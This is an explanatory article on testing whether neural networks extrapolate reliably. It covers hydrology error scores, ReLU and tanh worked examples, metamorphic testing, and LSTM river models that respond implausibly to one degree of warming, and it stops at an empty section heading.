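# Checking whether a neural network can be trusted to extrapolate beyond its training data: perturbation tests, operating-range analysis and their limits

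## What accuracy scores measure and what extrapolation means

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable coefficients, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the known answers in a set of examples. The trained network returns an answer for any input in the right format, even one unlike any of the examples. Extrapolation is prediction for inputs outside the region that the training data cover. People want it when they need to know about conditions that nobody has recorded, such as a flood larger than any on record or a river in a climate three degrees warmer than today's.

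A network's output doesn't show whether an input lies outside the training data. According to *Exactness at Inference* (2026), beyond the last training points the network keeps applying the piece of the function it fitted at the edge, either a straight-line trend or a constant, however far away the new input is. The answer may still be right if the real relationship continues in the same way, but finding out requires a further check. Hydrology and climate science provide many worked examples because networks in these fields are used to make predictions for a climate warmer than any in the records.

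### Models of rivers

A rainfall–runoff model predicts a river's flow from rain, temperature and other weather over its catchment, or basin, which is the land that drains into it. In a process-based model, equations describe how water enters and leaves a few stores, such as snowpack, soil and groundwater. Hydrologists calibrate the model by adjusting its parameters until the simulated flow matches the record from a river gauge. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, contains no such equations. It processes the weather data one day at a time and carries an internal memory from each day to the next. The memory matters because snow and groundwater can hold water for months or even years before it reaches the river.

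*Rainfall–runoff modelling using Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) networks* (Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues, 2018) tested LSTMs on 241 catchments in the United States. Their predictions were better than those of an established process-based model, the Sacramento model with a snow routine. *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin* (Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues, 2024) found that process-based models are more accurate when calibrated to a single catchment, whereas LSTMs are more accurate when trained on hundreds of catchments together.

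### Training, validation and test data

Modellers usually divide their data into training, validation and test sets. They fit the weights to the training data, then compare versions of the network on the validation data, for instance with a larger or smaller internal memory, and keep the best. Because this choice favours versions that happen to suit the validation data, they leave the test data untouched until the end and report the score on that. In *From hydrological laws to catchment models*, Xia (2026) compared a new process-based model with LSTMs, using the years 1989 to 2008 for training, 2009 and 2010 for selection, and 2011 to 2019 for testing.

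A good test score is evidence that the network has not merely memorised its examples, but it is much weaker evidence that the network can extrapolate, because the test data usually resemble the training data. If modellers draw the test days at random, a test day in March has close neighbours in the training data, with nearly the same amounts of snow and soil moisture. Using a later test period avoids that overlap, but the data still come from the same catchment, with the same seasons and mostly the same kinds of storm. The warming over a decade or two is also small compared with the temperature difference between January and July.

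In *Do Machine Learning Climate Models Work in Changing Climate Dynamics?*, Navarro, Li and colleagues (2025) compared testing on a later period with harder tests, using four networks that imitate conventional climate models with less computation. Their baseline test was a scenario with moderate future emissions. When they trained the networks on the years up to 2014 and tested them on 2015 to 2023, the error was lower than in the baseline in 37 of 40 comparisons, and at most two per cent higher in the other three. The error of one network, U-Net, rose by 45 to 67 per cent when they held back a low-emission scenario from training and by 27 to 69 per cent when they held back a high-emission one, but fell with a scenario between these extremes. The extreme scenarios were not harder for every network. The error of ConvLSTM, another of the four, hardly changed in any test.

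The comparison is rough. The baseline scenario runs to 2100, so it contains far more warming than the nine years ending in 2023, which may partly explain why the later period looked so easy. All these tests also used climate model output as the "truth".

### Root mean squared error and Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency

Suppose a gauge records a river's flow on five days and a model predicts it, both in cubic metres per second.

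| Day | Observed | Predicted | Squared error | Squared distance of observed flow from its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 25 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 25 | 25 | 6 | 40 |

Write o for an observed value, p for the prediction, ō for the mean of the observations (here 5) and n for the number of days. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error:

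RMSE = √( Σ(p − o)² / n ) = √(6 / 5) ≈ 1.10 m³/s

The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) divides the same squared errors by the spread of the observations around their own mean:

NSE = 1 − Σ(p − o)² / Σ(o − ō)² = 1 − 6 / 40 = 0.85

Perfect predictions score 1. Predicting the mean flow of 5 every day would give squared errors that add up to 40 and an NSE of 0, and a model that does worse than this gets a negative score. In a river that floods every May with the snowmelt, the mean is very easy to beat, so a high NSE there can be less impressive than it looks.

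Squaring gives large errors extra weight, and large errors tend to come with large flows, so high-flow errors strongly influence NSE, as *RiverFormer* (2026), a paper on streamflow forecasting, notes. In the table, the missed peak on day 3 accounts for four of the six units of squared error. Without that day, the RMSE improves from 1.10 to 0.71, but the NSE worsens from 0.85 to 0.77 because the remaining flows vary so little that even small errors are large relative to that variation.

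NSE can also fall while the error shrinks on real rivers. An LSTM in *Capabilities of Deep Learning Models on Learning Physical Relationships* (2021) had an RMSE of 190.9 m³/s in its validation years and 174.3 m³/s in its test years, yet its NSE fell from 0.879 to 0.800. The formulas for the two scores imply that the standard deviation of the flow dropped from about 549 to about 390 m³/s. Differences in NSE between periods therefore partly reflect how much the flow varied.

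A few days can also determine the score. *The Abuse of Popular Performance Metrics in Hydrologic Modeling* (2021) attributes this to the heavy tails of the squared errors, most of which are small while a handful are enormous. Gründemann, Knoben and colleagues (2026) warn in *Benchmarking large-domain model performance under sampling uncertainty* that the same model may therefore score very differently on a different choice of years.

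### What the Kling–Gupta efficiency adds

Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009), in *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria*, took the NSE apart. They showed that it depends on three things: the correlation r between predicted and observed flow, the ratio α of their standard deviations, and the difference between their means. If the means agree, NSE = 2αr − α². For a given r this expression is largest when α equals r, and r is practically always below 1. Tuning a model for the highest NSE therefore favours predictions that vary too little, with peaks too low and dry spells too wet. Gupta and colleagues proposed another score, the Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE), in which β is the ratio of the mean predicted flow to the mean observed flow:

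KGE = 1 − √( (r − 1)² + (α − 1)² + (β − 1)² )

For the five days in the table, r is 0.97 and β is exactly 1, but α is only 0.67 because the predictions range from 3 to 8 while the observations range from 2 to 10. The KGE is 0.67, well below the NSE of 0.85. Nearly all of the KGE's shortfall from a perfect score of 1 comes from α, and therefore from the predictions' narrow range.

NSE and KGE scores are not directly comparable. Knoben, Freer and Woods (2019), in *Inherent benchmark or not?*, calculated that predicting the mean flow every day gives a KGE of about −0.41, so a model with a negative KGE can still beat the mean. In one catchment with extremely variable flow, they added 0.7 millimetres a day to every observed value and treated the result as a prediction. Its average flow was 97 per cent too high, yet its NSE was 0.96, while its KGE was 0.03. Which score is more useful depends on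 the purpose, since the constant excess would scarcely matter to someone interested only in flood peaks.

Hydrologists still disagree about whether to use such scores at all. In *Comment on Williams (2025)*, Clark, Knoben and colleagues (2026) responded to a proposal to replace NSE and KGE with plain error measures such as RMSE. They accept that the efficiency scores mix up accuracy with the variability of the flow, but reply that RMSE does so too, and that shared scores allow models to be compared. This debate concerns how best to summarise errors against a record. The problem for extrapolation is that scores of this kind do not test how a model responds to a change in its inputs, or how it behaves outside the record, as Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *HydroTuring*.

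In Xia's results for 593 catchments in the United States, the new process-based model reached a median NSE of 0.765 in the test years, compared with 0.751 and 0.754 for two types of LSTM. On 602 British catchments, the process-based model scored 0.863 and the LSTMs scored 0.869 and 0.862. An average of several LSTMs still scored slightly higher than an average of several versions of the process-based model. Differences this small help little in choosing a model for a warmer climate, because models with nearly equal scores may give quite different predictions there.

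### Three senses of leaving the training data

If a catchment's training record has temperatures from −15 to 32 °C and daily rain of up to 70 millimetres, a day with 95 millimetres of rain is outside the range of one input. Checking each input's minimum and maximum is enough to detect this.

A day with 60 millimetres of rain at 1 °C is harder to recognise as extrapolation. Both values are familiar, but if all the heavy rain in the record fell in summer, the combination is new. Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber (2014), in *Here be dragons*, raised this problem in ecology, where researchers predict which regions a species could inhabit. Most methods for detecting extrapolation tested each variable separately and so missed new combinations.

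Li and colleagues describe a water system by six quantities and divide each into ten bins, which gives a million possible combinations, or regimes. Forty years of daily data contain 14,610 days, so they can cover at most 1.5 per cent of these regimes. The million includes many regimes that don't occur in nature, such as deep snow in lasting heat, but a long record can clearly still leave large gaps.

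The true relation between input and output may also change. If builders pave over the fields, the same storm sends more water into the river. The network's answer can then be wrong even when every input resembles the training data, and inspecting the inputs will not reveal the error.

Two terms from statistics distinguish these situations. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs while the true relation between input and output stays the same. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series* (2025) defines concept shift as a change in that relation while the distribution of the inputs stays the same, but *Generalization vs. Specialization under Concept Shift* (2024) mentions that some authors use the term for any change in distribution. "Out-of-distribution" inputs come from a different distribution than the training data. Their values can still all lie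 within the training range, as when a run of warm years sets no temperature record.

A warmer climate brings covariate shift. It may also change the relation between the inputs and river flow if the inputs leave out something that matters, such as carbon dioxide. Plants can lose less water through their leaves when the air holds more of it, so the same rain and temperature may leave more water for the river. We cannot always distinguish the two kinds of change from data. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of a changed relation is ill-defined where the old and new inputs do not overlap. If a river's earlier record stops at 32 °C, we cannot check whether its response to 38 °C has changed, because we have no earlier response to compare.

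The amount of warming is a poor guide to how far a network's inputs have shifted from the training data. *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (2021) cites networks that made large errors in estimating local air temperature when the climate was only two to three degrees warmer than in training. It also cites two networks, one for ocean currents and one for thunderstorms, that performed well under warming, perhaps because they relied on velocities, whose distribution had hardly changed.

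A stricter geometric definition of extrapolation is of little use here. Under this definition, a point is extrapolation if it lies outside the convex hull of the training data, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that with more than about a hundred inputs a new point almost never falls inside the hull. An LSTM that uses five weather variables for each of 365 days has 1,825 inputs, so by this standard practically every prediction is extrapolation, whether or not it is accurate.

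Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues use a looser idea, the "training envelope", meaning the ranges of data where training supports good performance by the network. Training on many catchments widens the envelope. A northern catchment that warms may come to resemble a southern one already in the training data, which is one of the better reasons to hope that an LSTM will work under some climate change.

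### Kinds of check

A perturbation test compares the network's outputs for an input and a changed copy of it, such as the same ten years of weather with every day one degree warmer. A range sweep moves one or more inputs from a minimum to a maximum, within or past the training range, and records the outputs. Distance measures estimate how far a new input lies from the training data. The last kind of check compares predictions with observations or simulations that the modellers held back for testing.

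Only a comparison with observations held back from training can show directly that a prediction is accurate. A perturbation test or a sweep shows how the network responds, and someone must then judge from physics or experience whether a real river would respond the same way. No observations exist yet for the climate of 2080. Researchers can leave the warmest years so far out of training and test the network on them, but those years are cooler than the ones they want to predict.

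Researchers can also test a network in a simulated warmer climate. *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models* (2018) reports that a network trained only on the simulated present climate failed in much warmer ones. The failure was clear because the original simulation provided the correct answers for comparison. But those answers also come from a model, so a network that reproduced them perfectly would reproduce whatever errors that model makes about a warmer world.

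## A network fitted to a simple curve

A network with two internal units is small enough to check by hand, and it can pass both a perturbation test and a range sweep while its predictions are badly wrong. The units here are rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which are common building blocks of neural networks. A ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Suppose the true relation is y = x², the training data cover x from 0 to 2, and training has produced this network:

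f(x) = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1)

Only the first unit is active up to x = 1, so the output is x. Beyond x = 1, the second unit adds 2(x − 1), which makes the output 3x − 2. The output therefore consists of two straight pieces that meet the parabola at x = 0, 1 and 2. The last two columns of the table show how much the true value and the output change when x increases by 0.1.

| x | x² | f(x) | True change | Network's change |
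|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.3 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 0.31 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.41 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 25 | 13 | 1.01 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 100 | 28 | 2.01 | 0.3 |

Between 0 and 2 the network's largest error is 0.25. At the first five values of x the squared errors add up to 0.125, and the squared distances of the true values from their mean of 1.5 add up to 10.875. The NSE is 1 − 0.125/10.875, or about 0.99. At x = 10 the network returns 28, but the true value is 100.

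The perturbation test adds 0.1 to x and requires the output to rise. It is a metamorphic test because the expected response is stated beforehand. The network passes at every x from 0 upwards, including x = 10, where its output rises by less than a sixth as much as the true curve does. A tester would have to know roughly how steep the true curve is at x = 10 to notice the difference.

A sweep from 0 to 10 doesn't reveal the problem either. The plot bends once, at x = 1, and then climbs by 3 for each unit of x, with no jumps, reversals or absurd values. Someone who knew that the curve should keep getting steeper would notice the problem, but in many real sweeps nobody knows the shape of the relation that well.

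### Adding a third unit

Adding the term −6·ReLU(x − 2) doesn't change any predictions or scores on the training range, because the new unit returns zero for every x up to 2. Past 2 the output falls, reaching 3.7 at x = 2.1, where the original network gives 4.3 and the true value is 4.41. The new network fails a sign test from 2 to 2.1 because its output drops from 4 to 3.7, but the original network passes. If the tester perturbs only inputs well inside the range, say from 1.8 to 1.9, both networks pass.

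The weight of −6 was an arbitrary choice, and other weights give other continuations:

| Weight on ReLU(x − 2) | Output at 2.1 | Output at 5 | Output at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 3.7 | −5 | −20 |
| −3 | 4.0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 (the original network) | 4.3 | 13 | 28 |
| 9 | 5.2 | 40 | 100 |
| True value | 4.41 | 25 | 100 |

All four networks give the same outputs for x between 0 and 2, so data from that range cannot favour one over another. A single observation far outside the range can mislead, because a reading at x = 10 would favour the network with weight 9, which is 60 per cent too high at x = 5.

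Training can't determine this weight's value either, because it adjusts each weight according to how the error on the examples changes with that weight, and here the error doesn't change. The weight stays at its starting value unless the modeller has added a penalty on large weights, which pulls it towards zero.

### Straight and flat continuations

If the data don't determine how the curve continues, the continuation depends on the network's design and training. A ReLU network has a finite number of bends, so far enough out it must become a straight line. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied how soon this happens along rays, which are straight paths outwards from the point where all inputs are zero. For an idealised network with two layers, infinitely many units and training in infinitely small steps, they proved that the slope along any ray approaches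 a constant, and that its difference from that constant shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance.

They then measured this in ordinary networks, using more than 2,000 combinations of data and training settings. They followed each network's output along 5,000 random directions, starting at the edge of the training data, and fitted a straight line to it. In over 96 per cent of cases, the line explained more than 99 per cent of the variation. A line fitted to x² between 1 and 11 explains about 96 per cent, so the networks' outputs were clearly straighter than a parabola.

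As expected, the ReLU networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They extrapolated linear functions well, provided the training data extended in every direction from the origin. When Xu and colleagues held one input constant in training, or allowed some inputs to take only positive values, the errors outside the training data were much larger. Missing combinations of inputs, such as heavy rain in cold weather, can also increase errors in this way.

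Training settings also affect whether a network extrapolates correctly. Two ReLUs can represent the absolute value |x| exactly, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the function is a straight line on each side of zero. Yet one network learned to extrapolate it correctly and another, trained with different settings, did not.

Networks with other units extrapolate differently. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, saturates. Its value is 0.76 at an input of 1, 0.995 at 3, and practically 1 beyond that. Once all the units in a layer have saturated, further increases in x hardly change the output, as with weight −3 in the table above. LSTMs also contain saturating units, which limits the size of the floods they can predict.

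Either continuation can be right if it matches the true curve. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, tanh networks extrapolated a tanh function well if the training range was wide enough, and two-layer networks whose units square their input extrapolated quadratics well. Four-layer networks of squaring units did not, because squaring three times produces polynomials of up to degree eight. A modeller therefore needs to know something about the true curve's shape beforehand to choose suitable units.

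### Drift towards a constant

An input can also become unfamiliar without any of its values growing large. A blurred photograph has ordinary pixel values, but it may be unlike anything in the training set. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports that in such cases predictions often drift towards a constant, the best single answer the network could give without seeing the input. For a network trained to minimise squared error, this is the average of the training outputs. A river model that did this would predict something close to the average flow, so nobody would notice a problem from the prediction alone.

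The evidence comes from eight datasets of images and text, three ways of measuring error in training, and both convolutional networks and transformers. To measure how unfamiliar a set of inputs was, Kang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily the classifier did this, the closer the network's outputs tended to be to the constant. Networks that predicted a range as well as a central value also tended to widen the range, which is a useful warning that a network predicting only a single value can't give.

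Their explanation is that, after training, a network's weights respond strongly to only a few patterns, which unfamiliar inputs match poorly. Each layer multiplies its inputs by these weights and adds fixed numbers called biases, so the signal from an unfamiliar input fades from layer to layer until the biases determine most of the output. In the networks they examined, the biases alone produced something close to the best constant. They also proved parts of this explanation for simplified ReLU networks.

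Kang and colleagues found exceptions to this drift towards a constant. When they altered images of handwritten digits to fool a classifier, its outputs moved away from the constant. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs drifted towards the constant when the photographs were blurred, but speckled noise made it predict higher ages. They suggest that the network may have treated the uneven texture as wrinkles. They don't claim to know in general when the drift will occur.

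Drift towards a constant is compatible with the straight lines of the ReLU experiments, because the inputs changed in different ways. Xu and colleagues moved inputs further and further in one direction. Kang and colleagues mostly changed the style or quality of images, and their proof covers only inputs up to a fixed maximum size. A record-breaking storm is probably more like the first case, and an unfamiliar sequence of ordinary days more like the second, but this is a guess because neither group tested river models.

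### A sine and its polynomial

The third ReLU unit might look like an artificial trick, since nobody would add it on purpose. But familiar functions can also agree closely over one range and part company outside it. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, used sin x and its degree-9 Taylor polynomial, a standard approximation to the sine near zero:

x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!

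Between −π and π, the polynomial and the sine never differ by more than about 0.007. The polynomial is 11.9 at 2π and about 796 at 3π, while the sine is zero at both points.

A network with five layers of 256 tanh units was trained on 128 exact values of the sine function between −π and π, then tested from π to 3π. Its average error, as a percentage of the average size of the true values, was 0.3 per cent inside the training range and 155.9 per cent outside it. Predicting zero everywhere would have given an error of 100 per cent. The network's curve had levelled off, as expected from saturating units. The same kind of network trained on the polynomial instead had an error of 100.5 per cent outside the range, so it didn't continue the polynomial either.

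An identical network then received the pair (sin x, cos x) instead of x, and its error was 0.3 per cent both inside and outside the training range. The pair repeats every 2π, so x = 7 produces the same input as x ≈ 0.72, which lies well within the training range. The test points outside that range therefore did not require this network to extrapolate.

The improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because one of the two new inputs is already the correct answer. The inputs also force the network's predictions to repeat, even if the true function doesn't. The same predictions were wrong by 99.8 per cent when measured against the polynomial. No one could have foreseen this from the small training error, because the two functions are so close over the training range.

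### How much data would be needed

With exact values, the sine and the polynomial are distinguishable in principle, because 0.007 is not zero. Real measurements contain noise, and then it becomes a matter of how many there are. Aguilar and colleagues proved a limit for any method of choosing between two candidate functions. Write ε for the root mean squared difference between the candidates over the training range, σ for the standard deviation of the noise and n for the number of measurements. No method that uses only these measurements can guarantee a probability of choosing correctly above

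Φ( √n · ε / 2σ )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 for large values. The ReLU networks with and without the third unit have ε = 0, so the limit is 0.5 for any n, which is no better than chance. For the sine and the polynomial, ε is 0.0016. With noise of 0.1, the limit is about 0.54 for 128 measurements, and raising it to 0.98 takes about 62,500.

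Modellers don't treat every function as equally likely, but assuming that the true one is smooth doesn't help them choose between these two candidates, because both are smooth everywhere. Smoothness is still a good reason to trust predictions between neighbouring training points.

When the noise is small or there are many measurements, Φ is close to 1 and the limit rules out nothing. This was the case in the sine experiment, which had no noise. The data contained enough information to tell the two functions apart, but the tanh network followed neither function beyond the training data.

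### Choosing the inputs

Aguilar and colleagues also tried x² itself, with 150 noisy measurements between 1 and 2 and a test range from 2 to 10. A tanh network had an error of 1.2 per cent inside the training range and 85.1 per cent outside it. By the same measure, the two-unit ReLU network from the start of this section has an error of 61 per cent between 2 and 10, so continuing in a straight line works somewhat better here than flattening out.

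Taking logarithms turns y = x² into a straight line, because log y = 2 log x. A linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.2 per cent outside the training range. A tanh network given the same logarithms still had an error of 83.3 per cent because it did not continue the straight line, so both the inputs and the model have to suit the true relationship.

A poor choice can cause large errors outside the training range. The exponential function 4^(x−1) equals x² at 1 and at 2 and stays close to it in between, but at 10 it is 262,144, while x² is 100. A regression that took the logarithm of y alone, which assumes exponential growth, was within 3.2 per cent of x² inside the training range and wrong by more than 9,999 per cent outside it.

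The fit inside the range also doesn't reliably show which inputs are better. In another experiment, the true function was a repeating function of two variables, and Aguilar and colleagues gave the network sines and cosines whose frequency was 10 per cent too low. Its error inside the range was 0.004, slightly better than the 0.008 it achieved with the correct frequency. Outside the range, its error was 0.258 with the wrong frequency and 0.008 with the correct one. The slightly wrong inputs were still better than the raw variables, which led to an error of 0.554 outside the range. But supplying sines and cosines for only some of the variables could make extrapolation worse. With four interacting variables, a network that received them for one, two or three variables had errors between 0.50 and 0.60 outside the range, compared with 0.35 when it received none.

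Physics can sometimes supply suitable inputs. Xu and colleagues trained networks to predict the motion of three bodies under gravity, with the bodies at least 30 metres apart, and tested the networks on bodies 1 to 20 metres apart. Networks that received only masses, positions and velocities extrapolated poorly. They did better when the inputs also included each body's gravitational pull on the others, calculated from the same masses and positions. The extra inputs added no information, but they left the network with a nearly linear relation to learn. Climate modellers also aim to improve extrapolation when they choose inputs whose range changes little as the world warms.

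### Testing just past the edge

Modellers can compare candidate models by holding back a strip of data at the edge of the range and seeing which model predicts it best. Aguilar and colleagues tried this with noisy values of a sine function. They fitted four regressions to 200 points between −π and 0: one on sin x and cos x, two polynomials of degree 7 and 9, and a straight line. The sine-and-cosine regression best predicted a strip of 100 points between 0 and π in all 300 trials. In cross-validation, which holds back a fifth of the training points at a time, it performed best in 244 trials, and a polynomial performed best in the other 56.

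The strip in this experiment was as wide as the training range, so using it means giving up or collecting a lot of data. Narrower strips were less reliable. With a strip 5 per cent as wide as the training range, 100 points gave the right choice 90 per cent of the time. At 0.6 per cent, the success rate was at most 69 per cent, which is worse than with cross-validation.

The two-unit network illustrates why the strip's width matters. Its error doesn't exceed the 0.25 it reaches in training until x is about 2.21, so a strip from 2 to 2.2 would not reveal the failure. A strip extending to 3 would, because the network predicts 7 there and the true value is 9. But a different network could follow x² closely all the way to 3 and contain a unit, such as −6·ReLU(x − 3), that only becomes active beyond that point.

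## Ten per cent more rain and one degree of warming in river models

Hydrologists can test a river model in the same way as the two-unit network. They make every wet day in a weather record a little wetter, or every day a little warmer, run the model again and check the direction of the response. These are called metamorphic tests, and they come from software engineering, where programmers often don't know the correct output.

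### Testing a program without knowing the correct output

Programmers usually test a program by comparing its output with a known correct answer, and they call the source of that answer a test oracle. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed a method for programs that have no practical oracle. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network whose links work in both directions. If the program returns a route of length 34, a tester can easily confirm that the route exists, but in a large network it is much harder to confirm that there is no shorter one.

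The tester can instead run the program again with the start and the destination swapped. The shortest distance must be the same in both directions, so if the second run doesn't return 34, at least one of the answers is wrong. The tester can also pick a point on the returned route and ask for the shortest distances from the start to that point and from there to the destination, which must add up to 34. The extra runs exposed the fault in a version of the program that Chen and colleagues wrote to replace the best distance found so far with a newer one even when the newer one was longer.

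In a metamorphic test, the tester runs the program on one input, changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect, runs the program again and compares the two outputs. The expected relation between them may be an equality, a sum or only a direction of change.

A program can pass such a test and still be wrong. One that returned zero for every pair of points would satisfy both relations in the route example. *Metamorphic Testing of a Deep Learning based Forecaster* (2019) reports a trial of 19 relations on a forecasting application already in use. The relations revealed eight issues, although the application had gone through the usual training and validation. The testers also planted 44 bugs in a reference version, and the relations caught 29.

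The relations in the route example follow from mathematics, while those for a river depend on someone's understanding of snow, soil and evaporation. According to *Bug or not Bug?* (2023), people currently choose relations by hand, which requires a deep understanding of both the program and its subject.

### Accuracy and consistency in German flood models

In *Reliability Assessment of Machine Learning Models in Hydrological Predictions Through Metamorphic Testing*, Yang and Chui (2021) applied the method to machine learning models that predict the size of floods in Germany. They counted a model's predictions for related inputs as consistent only if the predictions obeyed relations such as "more rain produces more runoff". To their surprise, a model's accuracy was uncorrelated with how consistent its predictions were.

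Choosing the most accurate of these models would therefore not have improved the chance of getting a consistent one. The accurate models weren't systematically less consistent either, so the result is no reason to prefer less accurate models.

*Consistent with knowledge or consistent with observation?* (2021), a conference abstract that appears to describe the same work, adds that when the inputs differed from the observations, many of the models often failed to predict higher flood peaks with more rain. This failure is serious because hydrologists have little doubt that more rain makes a flood larger. The effect of warming is harder to predict because it depends on the season and the amount of snow.

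### Two changes to the weather of twelve basins

Reichert, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of rain and warming separately in *Metamorphic testing of machine learning and conceptual hydrologic models*. They compared an LSTM with two process-based models, HBV and GR4neige, both with a snow routine. They trained the LSTM on 671 basins in the United States together, but calibrated the process-based models to one basin at a time. They fitted all three models to the 15 years from October 1980 and validated them on the next 15 years. The LSTM generally had the highest NSE in both periods.

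For the metamorphic tests, Reichert and colleagues chose 12 basins, four at low altitude with little snow, four at very high altitude and four in between. In each basin, all three models had an NSE between 0.82 and 0.92 in the fitting period and between 0.67 and 0.91 in the validation period. A poor fit is therefore unlikely to explain a strange response there. The selection was meant to reveal problems, and 12 basins chosen this way can't show how common those problems are.

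If Q(P, T) is the flow that a model predicts from a precipitation record P and a temperature record T, the two tests calculate these differences for every day:

ΔQ_P = Q(1.1·P, T) − Q(P, T)

ΔQ_T = Q(P, T + 1 °C) − Q(P, T)

Suppose a model predicts a day's flow as 4.0 millimetres with the recorded weather and 4.6 millimetres with 10 per cent more precipitation. Then ΔQ_P is 0.6 millimetres. Hydrologists often express flow as the depth of water it would form if spread over the whole basin. Multiplying precipitation by 1.1 leaves dry days dry, whereas adding a fixed amount would make it rain every day.

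Reichert and colleagues changed temperature and precipitation one at a time, although real climate change alters them together, because experts can predict the response to a single, simple change more confidently. They expected extra precipitation to increase flow, mostly when flow was already high. In warm basins, they expected one degree of warming to reduce flow, especially in summer, because more water would evaporate.

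In snowy basins, warming should increase river flow in autumn, winter and early spring, because more precipitation falls as rain and the snow melts earlier. Flow should decrease later in the year because the snow runs out sooner.

Even these expectations don't hold every day. Flood waves travel faster in deeper water, so extra rain can make a short flood arrive and recede slightly earlier. The flow is then lower for a few hours or days after the peak than it would have been without the extra rain. A tester who required ΔQ_P to be positive every day would fail a model that correctly reproduced this effect. Reichert and colleagues therefore compared the overall pattern with their expectation.

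They distinguished four outcomes:

| Outcome | Do the responses match the expectation? | Do the models agree with each other? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes, in direction | Not on the size |
| C | Only for some models or training choices | No |
| D | No | Yes |

Outcome A increases trust in the models. Outcome C points to a problem in at least some of them. Outcome D is the hardest to interpret, because either all the models share a flaw or the experts have overlooked something.

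### Opposite responses to warming

In the warm basins, all three models responded to the extra precipitation as expected and by similar amounts, which is outcome A. Warming produced outcome C. The process-based models predicted less flow, apart from brief increases when a flood peak shifted, but the LSTM often predicted more flow, particularly during floods. The amount of rain hadn't changed and evaporation should have increased, so the additional water has no obvious source. Reichert and colleagues found the same behaviour in all four warm basins and in different years.

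One degree of warming is small compared with the temperature differences among 671 basins across the United States. Most of the warmer days probably had temperatures that already appeared somewhere in the training data, so checking each input against its training minimum and maximum would have given little warning.

Reichert and colleagues considered whether the LSTM had extrapolated badly or had learned from other basins how vegetation and soil differ in a warmer climate, in which case its answer could be better than the experts'. The process-based models couldn't show which explanation was right, because their equations are based on much the same knowledge as the experts' expectation and could be wrong in the same ways.

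In the snowy basins, the LSTM passed both tests. It predicted the early rise in flow under warming and the later fall, but its responses to both the extra rain and the warming were generally smaller and smoother than those of the process-based models. The rise also tended to start later and the fall to end earlier. The intermediate basins gave similar results. In one of them, all the models agreed closely for the first half of the year, after which the LSTM's responses were smaller. Reichert and colleagues classed these results as outcome B and didn't judge which model was closer to reality.

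### Retraining without the mountains

To find out why the LSTM failed in the warm basins, Reichert and colleagues trained several new versions. They first looked at the basin descriptions that the network receives along with the weather, such as mean elevation, mean daily precipitation and the share of precipitation that falls as snow. These descriptions had stayed the same when the weather changed, so the network's inputs slightly contradicted each other. The network could also have used elevation as a substitute for temperature.

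Removing such descriptions didn't solve the problem. It also left the response to extra precipitation unchanged, which suggests that the network had based that response on the daily weather, not on the basin's average precipitation.

The other versions kept only basins below a certain mean altitude. Reichert and colleagues trained each one with five random seeds, which set the starting weights, in case a single training run had produced a poor model. Every version in the table passed the precipitation test in the warm basins.

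| Basins used for training | Mean altitude | Warming test in the warm basins |
|---|---|---|
| 671 | Any | Failed |
| 671, with fewer basin descriptions | Any | Failed |
| 515 | Below 1,000 m | Failed |
| 361 | Below 500 m | Failed |
| 211 | Below 300 m | Passed |

The version trained on 211 basins mostly predicted less flow under warming, as expected. Reichert and colleagues measured how far each version disagreed with the process-based models on days when the two predicted changes in opposite directions, ignoring very small responses. This disagreement shrank gradually as they removed more of the higher basins.

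All the versions in the table fitted the observed flow very well in both the fitting and validation periods, yet some responded to warming in one direction and some in the other. Unlike the ReLU networks with and without the third unit, these networks differed on the recorded data, but not enough to tell from their NSE which ones had the implausible response.

The result also shows that more training data does not always help. Adding mountain basins left the fit intact but worsened the modelled response of lowland basins to warming. Removing too many basins is also harmful. With only 99 basins, the validation NSE in one of the warm basins fell from 0.86 to 0.30. An accuracy score can therefore show that the training set is too small, but in this case it did not show that the set contained too many basins of the wrong kind.

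The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of removing mountains from the effect of using fewer basins, because none of the versions used 211 basins drawn at random from all altitudes. A larger training set can also improve the response to warming. *Assessing the physical realism of deep learning hydrologic model projections* (Wi and Steinschneider, 2022) tested networks with up to four degrees of warming. A network trained on over 500 basins gave mostly realistic projections, while one trained on 15 could produce misleading increases in annual runoff.

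### Brief warm spells in 672 catchments

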